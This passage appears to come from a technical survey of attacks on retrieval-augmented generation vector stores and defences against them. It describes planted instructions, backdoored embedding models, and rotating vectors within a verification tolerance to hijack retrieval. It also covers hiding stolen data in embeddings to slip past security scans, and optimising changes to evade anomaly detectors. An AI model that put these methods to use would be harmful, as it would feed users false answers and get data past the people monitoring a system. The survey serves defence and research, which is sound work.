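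Habler and colleagues' scanner examines the whole store, so it can find records regardless of how they were added. In their tests, it caught all the crafted hubs while flagging 0.4% of records. Scanning each subject separately also caught hubs aimed at one subject that a general scan had missed. Pathak and Sharma saw almost no benefit from scanning by subject, because a vector that attracted many questions on one subject usually attracted questions on others too. The exception was an isolated COVID-19 collection with only 50 questions, where both kinds of scan missed a hub. A specialised manual stored among unrelated documents could present a similar problem if few sample questions concern it.

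None of these methods is designed for the simplest alteration, in which one page's vector moves a few degrees closer to one question. The page need not appear in unusually many results, and text filters will not find it because its text is genuine. Many planted texts are exposed because they contain the target question, but an attacker who injects a record can leave the question out, since the vector alone gets the record retrieved.

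Recomputing every vector from its text removes both altered and injected vectors. The attacker's texts would remain in the store as ordinary planted text, with vectors that match their content. Li and colleagues consider recomputing too expensive to do often. For 138 million passages, they report that it takes more than ten hours on eight high-end graphics processors, or costs about $166 with one OpenAI embedding model and $1,079 with another. Those sums seem modest for a collection of that size. At the same prices, recomputing the vectors for a manual of a million tokens would cost 2 or 13 cents.

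### Backdoored embedding models

Recomputing the vectors assumes that the embedding model is sound. In a backdoor attack, which Li and colleagues describe but do not test, an attacker manipulates the data used to train or fine-tune the model. The model learns to map any text containing a certain trigger, such as a rare word, to a vector close to one the attacker has chosen. It embeds other texts normally, so ordinary tests may miss the backdoor.

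If a company adopts such a model, the attacker only has to get a page containing the trigger into the collection. The vector for a page about the wrong bolt could then be close to the vectors for questions about the right one. Nobody has altered the store, so recomputing the page's vector from its text with the same model would give the same result.

A clean model would give the page the correct vector, but the operator would have to re-embed the entire collection because different models' vectors are not compatible. Even vectors from two versions of the same model can be incompatible. When Li and colleagues embedded questions with an older version of the GTE model and searched vectors from the newer version, none of the top ten results matched those of a search that used the newer version throughout.

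## How to tell tampering from hallucination

When a mechanic reports a wrong torque, the engineer usually has her question, the answer and the page that the system cited. The obvious first test is to compare the answer with the page. A program that does this automatically is a groundedness checker. It can expose a hallucination but usually misses tampering, for the following reason:

1. A hallucinated answer departs from the retrieved text.
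2. An answer from a tampered store usually follows the retrieved text.
3. A checker that compares answers with retrieved text therefore catches the hallucination and passes the tampering.

The first premise is true by definition here. The second depends on how models behave, and it has exceptions.

| | Answer follows the retrieved text | Answer departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Store intact | 40.5 Nm, from the original page | 54 Nm, which no page supports |
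| Store altered | 76.5 Nm, from the page edited to 85 | 40.5 Nm, from the model's memory, although the edited page gives 85 |

A checker can tell which column an answer belongs to, but not which row. It passes both answers in the left column and flags both in the right, so it passes a wrong torque value and flags a correct one.

A more accurate checker would have the same problem. It receives the question x, the retrieved text z and the answer y, and computes some function g(x, z, y). If a typist's slip and an attacker's edit both put 85 on the page, then x, z and y are the same in both cases, and so is the result. Only outside information, such as a record of who changed the page, can distinguish the slip from the attack. A checker built on a language model might use its training data to flag 85 Nm as too much for such a bolt, but it would then be checking facts rather than groundedness.

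### Six hard cases

An attacker can plant an instruction by adding a page that gives no torque but tells the model to answer 90 Nm whenever someone asks about the bolt. If the model follows the instruction, its answer is a hallucination by the definition used here, because the instruction is not evidence that the torque is 90 Nm. A good checker flags the answer, and the engineer may then look for a fault in the model. This tampering looks like hallucination, and the second premise fails. If the checker is a language model, the instruction may mislead it too.

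Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, measured how often models ignore planted text. They turned questions from a multiple-choice exam set into short reference articles, then made versions that gave a wrong option as the answer. The table shows the percentage of 700 questions that each model answered correctly. For the last column, the search could return only false articles, and the scores are averaged over three versions of them.

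| Model | No documents | Correct articles | False articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 |

Opus often overrode the false articles, while Qwen usually followed them, even though it had answered more of the questions correctly without the articles. These public questions were probably in the models' training data, an advantage the models would not have with a private manual.

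When a model overrides an edited page and answers correctly, the checker flags the answer because it doesn't match the page. The flag is a useful warning if someone then reads the page. Methods that pull answers towards the retrieved text could remove this protection. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) propose one such method in *Grounded Decoding*. It relies more on passages with high relevance scores, which they note are not meant to verify factual correctness.

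Correct but unsupported answers also occur when nobody has tampered with the vector store, so a flag on such an answer is weak evidence of tampering. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products on 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, asking each question three times. Google's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct. OpenAI's answered in 12 trials, 6 of them correctly. The product from CustomGPT.ai, the researchers' own company, answered in 9 trials, also 6 of them correctly.

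An answer that repeats an honest error in the source, such as a mistyped torque value in a manual, is neither hallucination nor tampering, and the remedy is to correct the manual. Yang and colleagues intended their false articles to represent this kind of mis-entered content. They also tested numerical errors that left the stated answer correct, and accuracy stayed at 88–97%. That milder result does not apply to a mistyped torque value, because there the stated answer is wrong.

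An answer based on an outdated page is also faithful to its source but wrong. Nobody has altered the page, so this is a maintenance fault. It is hard to distinguish from an attack when two editions conflict, because planted texts such as CorruptRAG's are also written to look like updates.

If the attacker moves a vector so that the search returns the similar bolt's page, the checker passes the answer, as it would after an ordinary search error. If the search returns a page about ordering spare parts instead, the model may invent a torque value. That would be both tampering and hallucination, so the engineer would have to restore the vector and also get the model to decline when the page lacks an answer.

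Yang and colleagues replaced the articles with supposedly uninformative text, but this text evidently revealed many of the answers. Llama's accuracy was 42.3% without documents and 89–97% with the replacement text. So although the replacement lowered each model's accuracy by at most 5 points on average, this doesn't show that irrelevant pages do little harm.

**A saved hallucination.** Agents can store their past work as embeddings and search it later, as Mishra and colleagues describe. Suppose the model invents 54 Nm on Monday and the agent saves the figure as a note. On Tuesday the search returns the note, and the model repeats it. Tuesday's answer is faithful to the note, so a checker that compares answers with retrieved text could have caught the error only on Monday. A log of authorised changes would not expose the error either, because the agent had permission to write the note. The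 error starts as a hallucination but later behaves like planted text, so the best time to check the figure is before the agent saves it.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

Later diagnostic schemes, like the seven failure points, have no category for tampering. In one scheme, do Rosario and colleagues look for the correct answer in the logged text and record a retrieval failure if it is absent. They would record a retrieval failure for the page edited to 85 Nm. *Doctor-RAG* attributes a failure to reasoning if the evidence was sufficient. The edited page is sufficient context in the sense defined earlier, so that scheme could attribute the error to the model's reasoning.

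To diagnose a wrong answer, an engineer needs a log of the question, the full prompt, the model version and every retrieved chunk with its vector and rank. She also needs a trusted copy of the approved texts and vectors, stored where nobody with write access to the live store can change it. She compares the retrieved records with this copy, reruns the question on a clean store built from it, and then gives the model the correct page by hand. Each cause should produce a different pattern of results, though some patterns overlap.

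| Cause | Comparison with the trusted copy | Clean store | Right page supplied by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents or misreads something | No difference | Error can recur | Error can recur |
| An attacker edits the page to 85 Nm | Text differs | Error disappears | Error disappears |
| An attacker moves a vector | Vector differs | Error disappears | Error disappears |
| An agent saved a hallucination | Record missing from the copy | Error disappears | Error disappears |
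| The search makes an ordinary error | No difference | Error recurs | Error disappears |
| The approved page is wrong or outdated | No difference | Error recurs | Error disappears |

A difference from the trusted copy does not prove tampering, because it may come from an authorised revision that has not yet reached the copy. A match does not prove that the store is sound either, because an attacker may have planted the text before the operator made the copy. The comparison can also miss a vector that someone moved away from the question, because the right page then never appears in the log and every page that does appear is genuine. The engineer therefore also has to look up the page that should have been retrieved and check its vector.

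The clean-store test isolates the effect of the stored material. Yang and colleagues isolated this effect on a large scale by keeping the questions, prompt and search index fixed and using a filter to choose which articles the search could return. Llama's fall from 98.6% to 27.2% must therefore have come from the articles. A clean store with different chunk boundaries or a different embedding model would not support that conclusion, because either change can reorder the results. But reusing the embedding model also preserves any backdoor in it.

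Chance can also make an error disappear. If the model gives a certain wrong answer with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it never appears in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the model produces the error with probability p = 0.2 on each run, regardless of tampering, a single run on the clean store will miss it 80% of the time. Ten runs will all miss it 11% of the time, and it takes 14 to reduce that to below 5%. The engineer should repeat the question equally often on the live store and the clean one, then compare how often the error occurs.

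An error that recurs in every run may still be a hallucination. Google's product answered at least 17 of the 18 unanswerable questions all three times, without any tampering. A model may have learned a false fact, or it may misread the same sentence each time. Systems that always pick the most probable token will also produce nearly identical answers, so repeating the question adds little evidence. Conversely, tampering can look like random error if a planted page affects the model's answers only occasionally.

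Supplying the right page tests whether the model can answer from it. If the model still outputs 54 Nm, there is a reasoning-layer error, although the store may also have a fault. If it now outputs 40.5 Nm, the original error probably arose before generation, but it could have come from either search or tampering. The engineer should replace only the wrong page and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, because the nine other pages may have caused the original error, and supplying the correct page alone could hide that.

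### Tracing planted passages

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without a trusted copy to compare against. The system, RAGForensics, starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It retrieves the top k texts and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the texts that are and searches again until it has k texts that are not.

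RAGForensics was tested on two versions of PoisonedRAG and on planted instructions, using three question sets and 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and question set. It wrongly flagged 0.4–2.7% of the legitimate texts and missed 0–3.2% of the planted ones. A simpler method, asking the answering model which texts it had used, missed 17–33% of PoisonedRAG's texts.

These low error rates apply when the wrong answers come from planted text. RAGForensics looks for texts that support the wrong answer, but a page with a typing error or outdated information also supports it. So does the similar bolt's page after an attacker moves its vector. That page is correct and another mechanic may need it, so the proper repair is to restore the vector rather than delete the page.

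Removing the traced texts and rerunning the question approximates a clean store. In these tests, it cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to between 0% and 12%, but the system then answered only 40–84% of the questions correctly. The rest were refusals or other errors. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues also added a text with the correct answer and told the model to prefer it, accuracy rose to 96–100%. Most of the remaining failures therefore seem to have come from missing information rather than an inability to use it.

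One proposed rule is that if the same wrong answer returns after the traced texts are removed, the cause was not an attack. This rule fails when the tracing misses a planted text. On HotpotQA, the attacker's answer still came back for 6–12% of questions, and applying the rule would have wrongly ruled out an attack in those cases.

In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, later found a more serious weakness. They tested RAGForensics on attacks that make a system refuse to answer, and it missed 61–80% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and 54–87% on HotpotQA. They attribute the misses to instructions in those texts that also misled the model judging them.

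Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's opinion. It works down the search ranking in groups of k texts, asking the question with each group as the only context, and stops when half of the groups fail to reproduce the wrong answer. It then gives each text three scores:

- how close its embedding is to the question's;
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text;
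- how probable that model finds the wrong answer after reading the text.

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, divides the texts into two clusters and treats the higher-scoring cluster as planted. Against nine attacks on five question sets, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of legitimate texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. ContextCite, a general tool for finding which texts influenced an answer, had false-positive and false-negative rates of 24–36% on Natural Questions.

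Dividing texts into two clusters always marks some as suspect, even if none were planted. Zhang, Xin and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. This identified 97% of the errors in a test without an attack, but that figure doesn't show how often the method would dismiss a real attack. An attacker could, for example, plant a false answer that the model already gives without documents. The opposite mistake is likely with a private manual. A model with no training data about the bolt will not reproduce a typist's 85 from memory, so RAGOrigin would search for planted text among legitimate pages.

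Both tracing systems also depend on honest reports. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get the genuine page deleted, so the researchers recommend that a person review the evidence. Neither study tested altered vectors.

### Detecting poisoned answers inside the model

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) examines the model's activations rather than the texts. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The method records them for the prompt's last token at every layer. A second, smaller network learns to place the activations behind correct answers close together and those behind poisoned answers elsewhere. It then gives a new answer the label of the nearest labelled example.

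Across five models and three question sets, RevPRAG detected 97.0–99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1–7.0% of correct ones. The models were small, from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to Llama 2 (13 billion). The method requires access to a model's activations, so a company using a closed model through an online service cannot apply it, though the model's provider could.

The test included only correct and poisoned answers, so it doesn't show that RevPRAG can distinguish tampering from hallucination. A detector that recognised false answers of any kind could have scored just as well. This is a real possibility, because LLM Factoscope, a hallucination detector, caught 94–95% of the poisoned answers on Llama 3 8B with a false alarm rate of 2–3%. RevPRAG may also respond to the planted text itself, because it records the activations before the model starts writing its answer.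 A stronger test would add ordinary hallucinations and unintentional errors in the sources as separate categories.

Other work has examined models' internals for signs of hallucination only. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traces how parts of the prompt contribute to an answer and compares correct answers with errors made when relevant evidence was available. In correct answers, the model combined evidence more deeply, and the question guided this process more closely. But a model could combine evidence in the same way when it calculates 76.5 Nm from the edited page, because only the page is wrong.

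## Integrity checks on stored vectors

Each record in the mechanic's vector store pairs a page of the manual with a vector. An engineer can ask three questions about it:

- Has anyone changed the record since an authorised source signed it?
- Does the vector match the text?
- Is the text true?

A digital signature reveals changes made to a record after it was signed. The publisher computes the signature from the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that secret key and that the record has not changed. To test whether the vector matches the text, a verifier runs the text through the embedding model again and compares the result with the stored vector.

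| What happens to the record | Signature check | Recomputed vector |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker moves the vector after signing | Fails | Differs |
| An attacker changes 45 to 85 after signing and updates the vector to match | Fails | Matches |
| An insider moves the vector before signing | Passes | Differs |
| Someone writes 85 instead of 45 before signing | Passes | Matches |

The last record passes both checks, because nobody changed it after signing and its vector correctly represents the false text.

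### Data hidden in embeddings

In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) proposed a signature scheme for vectors to counter data theft rather than wrong answers. The thief is an insider who can add documents to the system and read backups of the vector store. The company's security software scans documents for confidential material but does not examine the numbers in the vectors. The insider therefore cannot send out the payroll file directly, but instead encodes it in small changes to the embeddings, and an accomplice decodes it from a backup.

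One way to encode data is by rotation. The insider treats two of the vector's numbers as the coordinates of a point and turns the point through an angle. With 1,024 possible angles, each turn encodes 10 bits. A vector of d numbers contains ⌊d/2⌋ separate pairs, so at b bits per pair it can hold

⌊d/2⌋ × b bits

For an OpenAI model with 3,072 numbers per vector, this comes to 15,360 bits, or 1,920 bytes. Using all of it would make the vector useless for search. Keeping the cosine similarity to the original above 0.7 leaves about 290 bytes. The accomplice also needs the original vectors to work out the angles.

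Wanger tested whether two standard anomaly detectors could detect altered vectors. Isolation Forest flags points that a few random splits separate from the rest, and One-Class SVM draws a boundary around normal examples. Wanger trained both on 27 clean vectors and then used them to score 41 others, with and without alterations. The table reports AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered vector as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

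| Alteration | Cosine with the original | Isolation Forest | One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak random noise | 0.964 | 0.638 | 0.796 |
| Medium noise | 0.874 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Strong noise | 0.336 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The same shift for every vector | 0.527 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Small rotations | 1.000 | 0.498 | 0.501 |

The detectors did no better than chance on small rotations. Wanger got the same result with four other embedding models and with a collection of 16,763 medical chunks. However, these rotations can hide only a little data, because they move the vectors so little that the cosine rounds to 1.000. Larger rotations of the OpenAI embeddings were easier to detect. One-Class SVM scored 0.58 when each vector carried 64 bytes, 0.92 at 256 bytes and 1.00 at 512.

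On the medical collection, the detector was trained on 6,705 clean vectors and already scored 0.83 at 64 bytes. Wanger credits the larger training set, but the vectors in that test had only 768 dimensions, so the same amount of data also rotated them further.

An attacker who knows the detector can evade it. One-Class SVM had a perfect score of 1.000 at detecting random noise of a certain size. When Wanger optimised changes within the same size limit to evade it, its score fell to 0.000, meaning that it rated every altered vector as more normal than every clean one. The altered vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals. Wanger did not test whether such changes could also carry data.

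An attacker who only wants to change a ranking can do it by moving a vector slightly. The weak noise moved vectors by about 15 degrees, three times the margin in the bolt example, and Isolation Forest caught about 10% of them at a setting that flagged 1% of clean vectors. It would probably miss a single page whose vector had been turned by 6 degrees.

### Signing the vector, the text and the model

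Wanger's signature scheme, VectorPin, relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. VectorPin works as follows:

1. The embedding service computes one hash from the text and another from the exact bytes of the vector.
2. It puts both hashes in a small file with the model's name, the vector's length and number format, and the time.
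3. It signs the file with its secret key and stores it with the vector.
4. A verifier later checks the signature, computes the hashes again from the stored text and vector, and compares them with the signed ones.

If an attacker turns the similar bolt's vector from 25 to 19 degrees, its hash no longer matches. Even a turn of a thousandth of a degree would break the match if it changed any stored byte. The verifier needs no tolerance because it only compares the stored bytes with a fingerprint of the same bytes, without running the embedding model. VectorPin therefore catches every alteration in Wanger's experiments by design, including those the detectors missed.

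The verifier reports a forged signature, an altered vector, changed text and an unexpected model as separate results. An operator might quarantine a record with an altered vector at once, while changed text may only mean that someone revised the page and forgot to re-sign it.

Wanger suggests checking chunks just before they reach the language model and checking the whole store on a schedule. A check on retrieved chunks would miss pages that an attacker has hidden by moving their vectors away from the question, but the scheduled check covers them.

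### What a signature cannot guarantee

An attacker who steals VectorPin's signing key can sign any vector. An insider who controls the embedding service doesn't need to steal the key, because the service will sign malicious vectors too. If someone changes a number on a page from 45 to 85 before the page reaches the service, VectorPin signs the false page and its correctly computed vector.

An attacker can also copy a genuine record, signature included, from one collection to another. Suppose the manufacturer has raised the torque from 45 to 50 Nm and moved the old page to an archive. If an attacker copied the archived page back into the current collection, it would pass verification. VectorPin lets the publisher include a collection and record identifier among the signed fields, but this is optional. Each signature covers a single record, so checking signatures cannot detect that someone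 has deleted a record.

These limits matter only where somebody signs the vectors. Wanger surveyed the documentation of Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS in May 2026. The first five have their own login controls and encrypted connections, pgvector inherits them from PostgreSQL, and FAISS, a software library, leaves them to the application. None of the seven had a built-in integrity check for vectors, a detector for unusual vectors on arrival, or signatures showing where a vector came from. The survey does not cover checks that operators have added.

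### Every tolerance leaves room to move

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study an attacker whose signatures are valid, such as an insider at the publisher. The target device works offline and receives updates as signed packs of text and precomputed vectors. Packs include vectors because small devices are slow to compute them. A Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer, took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages. In this attack, every text in the pack would pass human review, but some vectors do not represent their texts.

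The device can recompute each vector and compare it with the one in the pack. Two honest computations rarely agree to the last digit, so the obvious rule is to accept a vector v for a text t if it is close enough to the device's own result f(t):

cos(v, f(t)) ≥ τ

The tolerance τ allows the attacker to turn any vector by up to arccos τ without failing the check. The attacker's best move is to turn the nearest competitor straight towards the question. As explained earlier, the competitor takes first place once it turns by more than the angular margin, so an attacker can hijack a question q with margin m(q) if

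m(q) < arccos τ

(If the right page's vector points exactly at the question, no competitor can get closer.) For a set of questions Q, the share that an attacker can hijack is therefore

HR(τ) = (number of questions in Q with m(q) < arccos τ) / (number of questions in Q)

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. An operator can compute the exposure from untampered vectors and a log of past questions, without simulating an attack.

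In the bolt example, turning the competitor's vector 6 degrees toward the question moves it from 25 degrees away to 19, closer than the right page at 20. The cosine between the old and new vectors is cos 6° = 0.9945, so a tolerance of 0.99 accepts the change. A tolerance of 0.999 permits a turn of only 2.56 degrees, which leaves the competitor second, at 22.44. But an attacker who can alter both pages could turn the right page away from the question as well, to 22.56 degrees, and the competitor would rank first.

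The published exposures assume the attacker alters only one vector. They cover SQuAD questions for which the right page ranked first, with two open embedding models, BGE-M3 and the smaller MiniLM. The last two columns are for an attacker who does not know the user's wording and instead turns the competitor's vector towards the average vector of other questions about the same passage.

| Tolerance τ | Largest permitted turn | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
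|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

Even with a cosine threshold of 0.999, 25% of the questions that the search got right remain exposed with one model and 17% with the other. Among all answerable questions, including those that the search already got wrong, the shares are about 19% and 12%. These shares count questions that an attacker could hijack one at a time. Nobody has shown that a single altered store could hijack all of them together, and it may not be possible, because moving a vector towards one question may move it away from another.

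Some of the exposure at very small angles is harmless, because swapping a page for an exact copy changes nothing for the reader. Across five document collections, a tolerance of 0.04 degrees exposed up to 5.5% of questions, but most of those had an exact copy of the right page as their nearest competitor. Without the copies, the exposure was at most 1.2%.

### Why honest computations disagree

The check needs a tolerance because different machines can compute slightly different vectors from the same text. Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101.

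*OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a graphics processor may split a sum into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware, while another processor adds from one end to the other. The batch size, which is the number of texts a machine processes together, can also change the order. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found differences of about one ten-millionth in individual vector entries when they changed the batch size, and similar differences between a desktop processor and the Raspberry Pi.

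Even tiny differences in embeddings can affect retrieval. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that every set of embeddings changed in a repeat run with the same software and settings. The retrieved passages and prompts changed for 126 of 776 items. Some of those changes may have had another cause, because the software that reads scanned pages also gave different text for 10 documents.

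Computing with 8-bit whole numbers, a common way to speed up small devices, produces much larger differences. In the version that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested, the software chose its rounding scale from the texts in each batch, so the other texts could change an entry by up to 0.03. To accept about 99.9% of honest MiniLM vectors computed this way, a verifier using ordinary precision has to set τ to 0.904. At that tolerance, an attacker who knows the question can hijack it in nearly every case (last row of the table). The tolerance comes from MiniLM, so the BGE-M3 figure in the same row is only an illustration.

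A verifier can compare vectors exactly if it can reproduce the publisher's computation bit for bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical results from language models by fixing the hardware model, the software, the number format and the division of work between processors. Changing the rest of the batch usually altered the results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) instead fixed the order of additions and got identical results on three generations of graphics processors for matrix multiplications, which make up much of a model's work. Extending this method to a complete embedding model would let a verifier reject any vector that differs from the recomputed one.

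### Compressed vectors

Vector stores often compress vectors to save memory, which creates a further difference between the stored vector and a recomputed one. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of 256 fixed levels in the 8-bit version, or one of 16 in the 4-bit version. Product quantisation splits the vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the most similar entry in a codebook of typical pieces. Binary storage keeps only the sign of each number.

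A check that accepts all untampered records must tolerate the largest error that compression causes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured that error for five document collections and both embedding models, then used the margin law to compute the exposure.

| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions an attacker can hijack |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit scalar quantisation | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
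| 4-bit scalar quantisation | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 41–47° | 100% |

They also attacked a product-quantised FAISS store of 57,638 financial documents. For each of 60 target questions, they chose an irrelevant document that originally ranked between 11th and 60th. They replaced its codes with the codebook entries that raised its score most, then undid the least useful replacements until the vector passed the check. All 60 altered vectors passed, and 25% of the chosen documents reached first place.

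The 25% is lower than the 100% in the table partly because the task was harder. The margin law assumes that the attacker promotes the nearest competitor by any permitted turn, whereas this attack had to promote a more distant document using only entries from the codebook. A better search for replacements might have succeeded more often. The integrity check that failed was added by the researchers to represent an audit that an operator might run, and is not part of FAISS.

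Compression also complicates signatures. VectorPin signs the bytes of an uncompressed vector, but a product-quantised store may keep only an approximation. In one of Wanger's tests, FAISS returned vectors whose cosine similarity to the originals was 0.76 or 0.88, depending on the compression, so their hashes could not match. When Wanger enabled 8-bit compression in Qdrant, it still returned the original vectors because it used the compressed copies only for searching. VectorPin would verify only the originals, so someone with access to the database's files might be able to alter a compressed copy, which influences the ranking, without causing a signature to fail.

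### How a hidden note stopped a model from answering

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the effect on answers with 100 SQuAD questions and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model running on the Raspberry Pi. They added to the documents an editorial note stating that the requested information was not in the collection. The note's real vector would have kept it out of the search results, so they gave it a vector as close to each question as the check allowed. The model received three chunks per question.

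| Check on vectors | Note reached the model | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Attack, τ = 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Attack, τ = 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% | 11% |

With the looser tolerance, the share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.39 because the note led the model to refuse to answer. The share of wrong answers hardly changed. The mechanic would probably have been told that the manual gave no torque for her bolt, rather than given a false torque. The experiment therefore does not measure how often a vector attack produces a false answer.

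The strict tolerance worked well here, although it exposes up to a quarter of questions to hijacking. Rotating a stored vector by 2.56 degrees is often enough to swap two similar pages in the ranking, but rarely enough to bring an unrelated note into the top three. It would therefore be easier for an attacker to get the mechanic to use the similar bolt's torque than to get an unrelated note retrieved.

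### Comparing codes instead of vectors

For compressed stores, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose comparing the compressed codes. The verifier proceeds in five steps:

1. It recomputes the vector from the text.
2. It compresses the result with a codebook from a trusted source.
3. It compares its own codes with the stored ones.
4. Where they differ, it accepts the neighbouring code only if its own value lies so close to the boundary between the two that rounding could explain the difference.
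5. It replaces the accepted codes with its own, which is called canonicalisation.

Suppose the levels for one entry are 0.12 and 0.13, with the boundary at 0.125. The verifier computes 0.1249999 and rounds it to 0.12. An honest publisher's machine computes 0.1250001 and rounds it to 0.13. The verifier accepts 0.13 because its own value is very close to the boundary, but it stores 0.12. If it had computed 0.122, it would have rejected 0.13.

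The guard width is the distance from the boundary between two codes within which the verifier accepts either one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested it on a desktop with an Nvidia graphics processor, an Apple laptop and the Raspberry Pi. With 8-bit codes and no guard, about 99% of honest MiniLM vectors and 91% of honest BGE-M3 vectors matched exactly. A guard width of 0.0000003 for MiniLM and 0.000003 for BGE-M3 was enough to accept every honest vector.

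Product-quantised codes agreed even more often, matching in at least 99.995% of vectors without any guard. Coarse compression introduces errors too large for a comparison of angles to be useful, but it makes codes easier to compare because tiny rounding differences seldom push a value across a boundary.

Canonicalisation stops a dishonest publisher from choosing whichever permitted code suits the attack. Without it, that choice exposed no questions with MiniLM and at most 0.16% with BGE-M3 at the guard widths above. The full procedure detected and repaired all 60 altered vectors in the FAISS attack.

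If the verifier compares each stored code with its own before overwriting it, a mismatch alerts the operator to tampering and gives them a reason to investigate the publisher and reject the rest of the pack. Overwriting every code without comparing would produce the same search results, but the operator would never learn of the tampering.

### The cost of recomputing

A device that uses uncompressed vectors can likewise discard the vectors in the pack and search with ones it computes itself. The Raspberry Pi needed 73 seconds to embed 1,745 short passages with MiniLM at ordinary precision, or 42 seconds with 8-bit arithmetic. The 29 minutes mentioned earlier were for BGE-M3, a much larger model.

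Recomputing is more of a burden while the language model is answering. Checking eight records per second slowed the model's output by 23–31%, from about 5.1 tokens per second to 3.5–4.0, and the slowest 1% of tokens took more than twice as long to appear. Checking all 1,745 passages at eight per second would take just under four minutes. Embedding them at full speed slowed the language model by 64–74%, so it makes sense to run the check when nobody is asking questions.

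Recomputing the vectors takes little time on larger machines. An Apple M2 laptop recomputed MiniLM vectors for all 57,638 financial documents in 277 seconds on its CPU and 106 seconds on its GPU. An operator could run this check whenever new records arrive and repeat it overnight.

The evidence for code-level verification comes from a single study with two embedding models, English text and fairly small collections. The study measured its guard widths on those samples, so another model or processor might need wider ones. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for securagen.ai, which funded the study and develops commercial software in this area. They have released their code and data, so others can repeat the tests.

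### Correct vectors and incorrect searches

Large vector stores save time by comparing a question with only some of their vectors. Many use a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. An attacker who removes the links to the right page can hide it from the search even though its text and vector are genuine. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested only stores without such links. They note that the text alone does not determine the links, so checking the links requires other methods.

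One approach, verifiable search, is for customers who do not trust the company hosting their vectors. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to the contents of the index. In *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (2026), the customer receives the parts of the index's graph needed to check the search, confirms that those parts belong to the committed index, and repeats the search on them.

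*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify, without seeing the stored vectors, that the company ran the published search procedure on the committed data. *Atlas* (2026) provides proofs for searches that follow a graph, more efficiently than earlier systems.

Such a proof would reveal that a company had returned the similar bolt's page when the right page ranked first. But if an attacker had moved a vector before the company committed to the index, the search would be correct for the altered index and the proof would still be valid. To detect both problems, an operator also has to check the vectors against their texts before committing to them.

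### What official guidance covers

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends strict access controls, data from trusted sources only, regular audits of the knowledge base, and logs that nobody can alter. Access controls make it harder for an outsider to change vectors, and logs may help an engineer trace a change afterwards. But OWASP does not explain how an audit should check that a vector matches its text. Its example of poisoning is a job applicant's CV with instructions in white text on a white background. The remedy it gives is to look for hidden text and validate documents before adding them, which would not catch an altered vector attached to a genuine page.

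France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also published guidance, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, on 17 November 2026. It covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of RAG systems, and how they access, select and use external sources. According to ANSSI, attackers are already using some of the published attacks on components of these systems.

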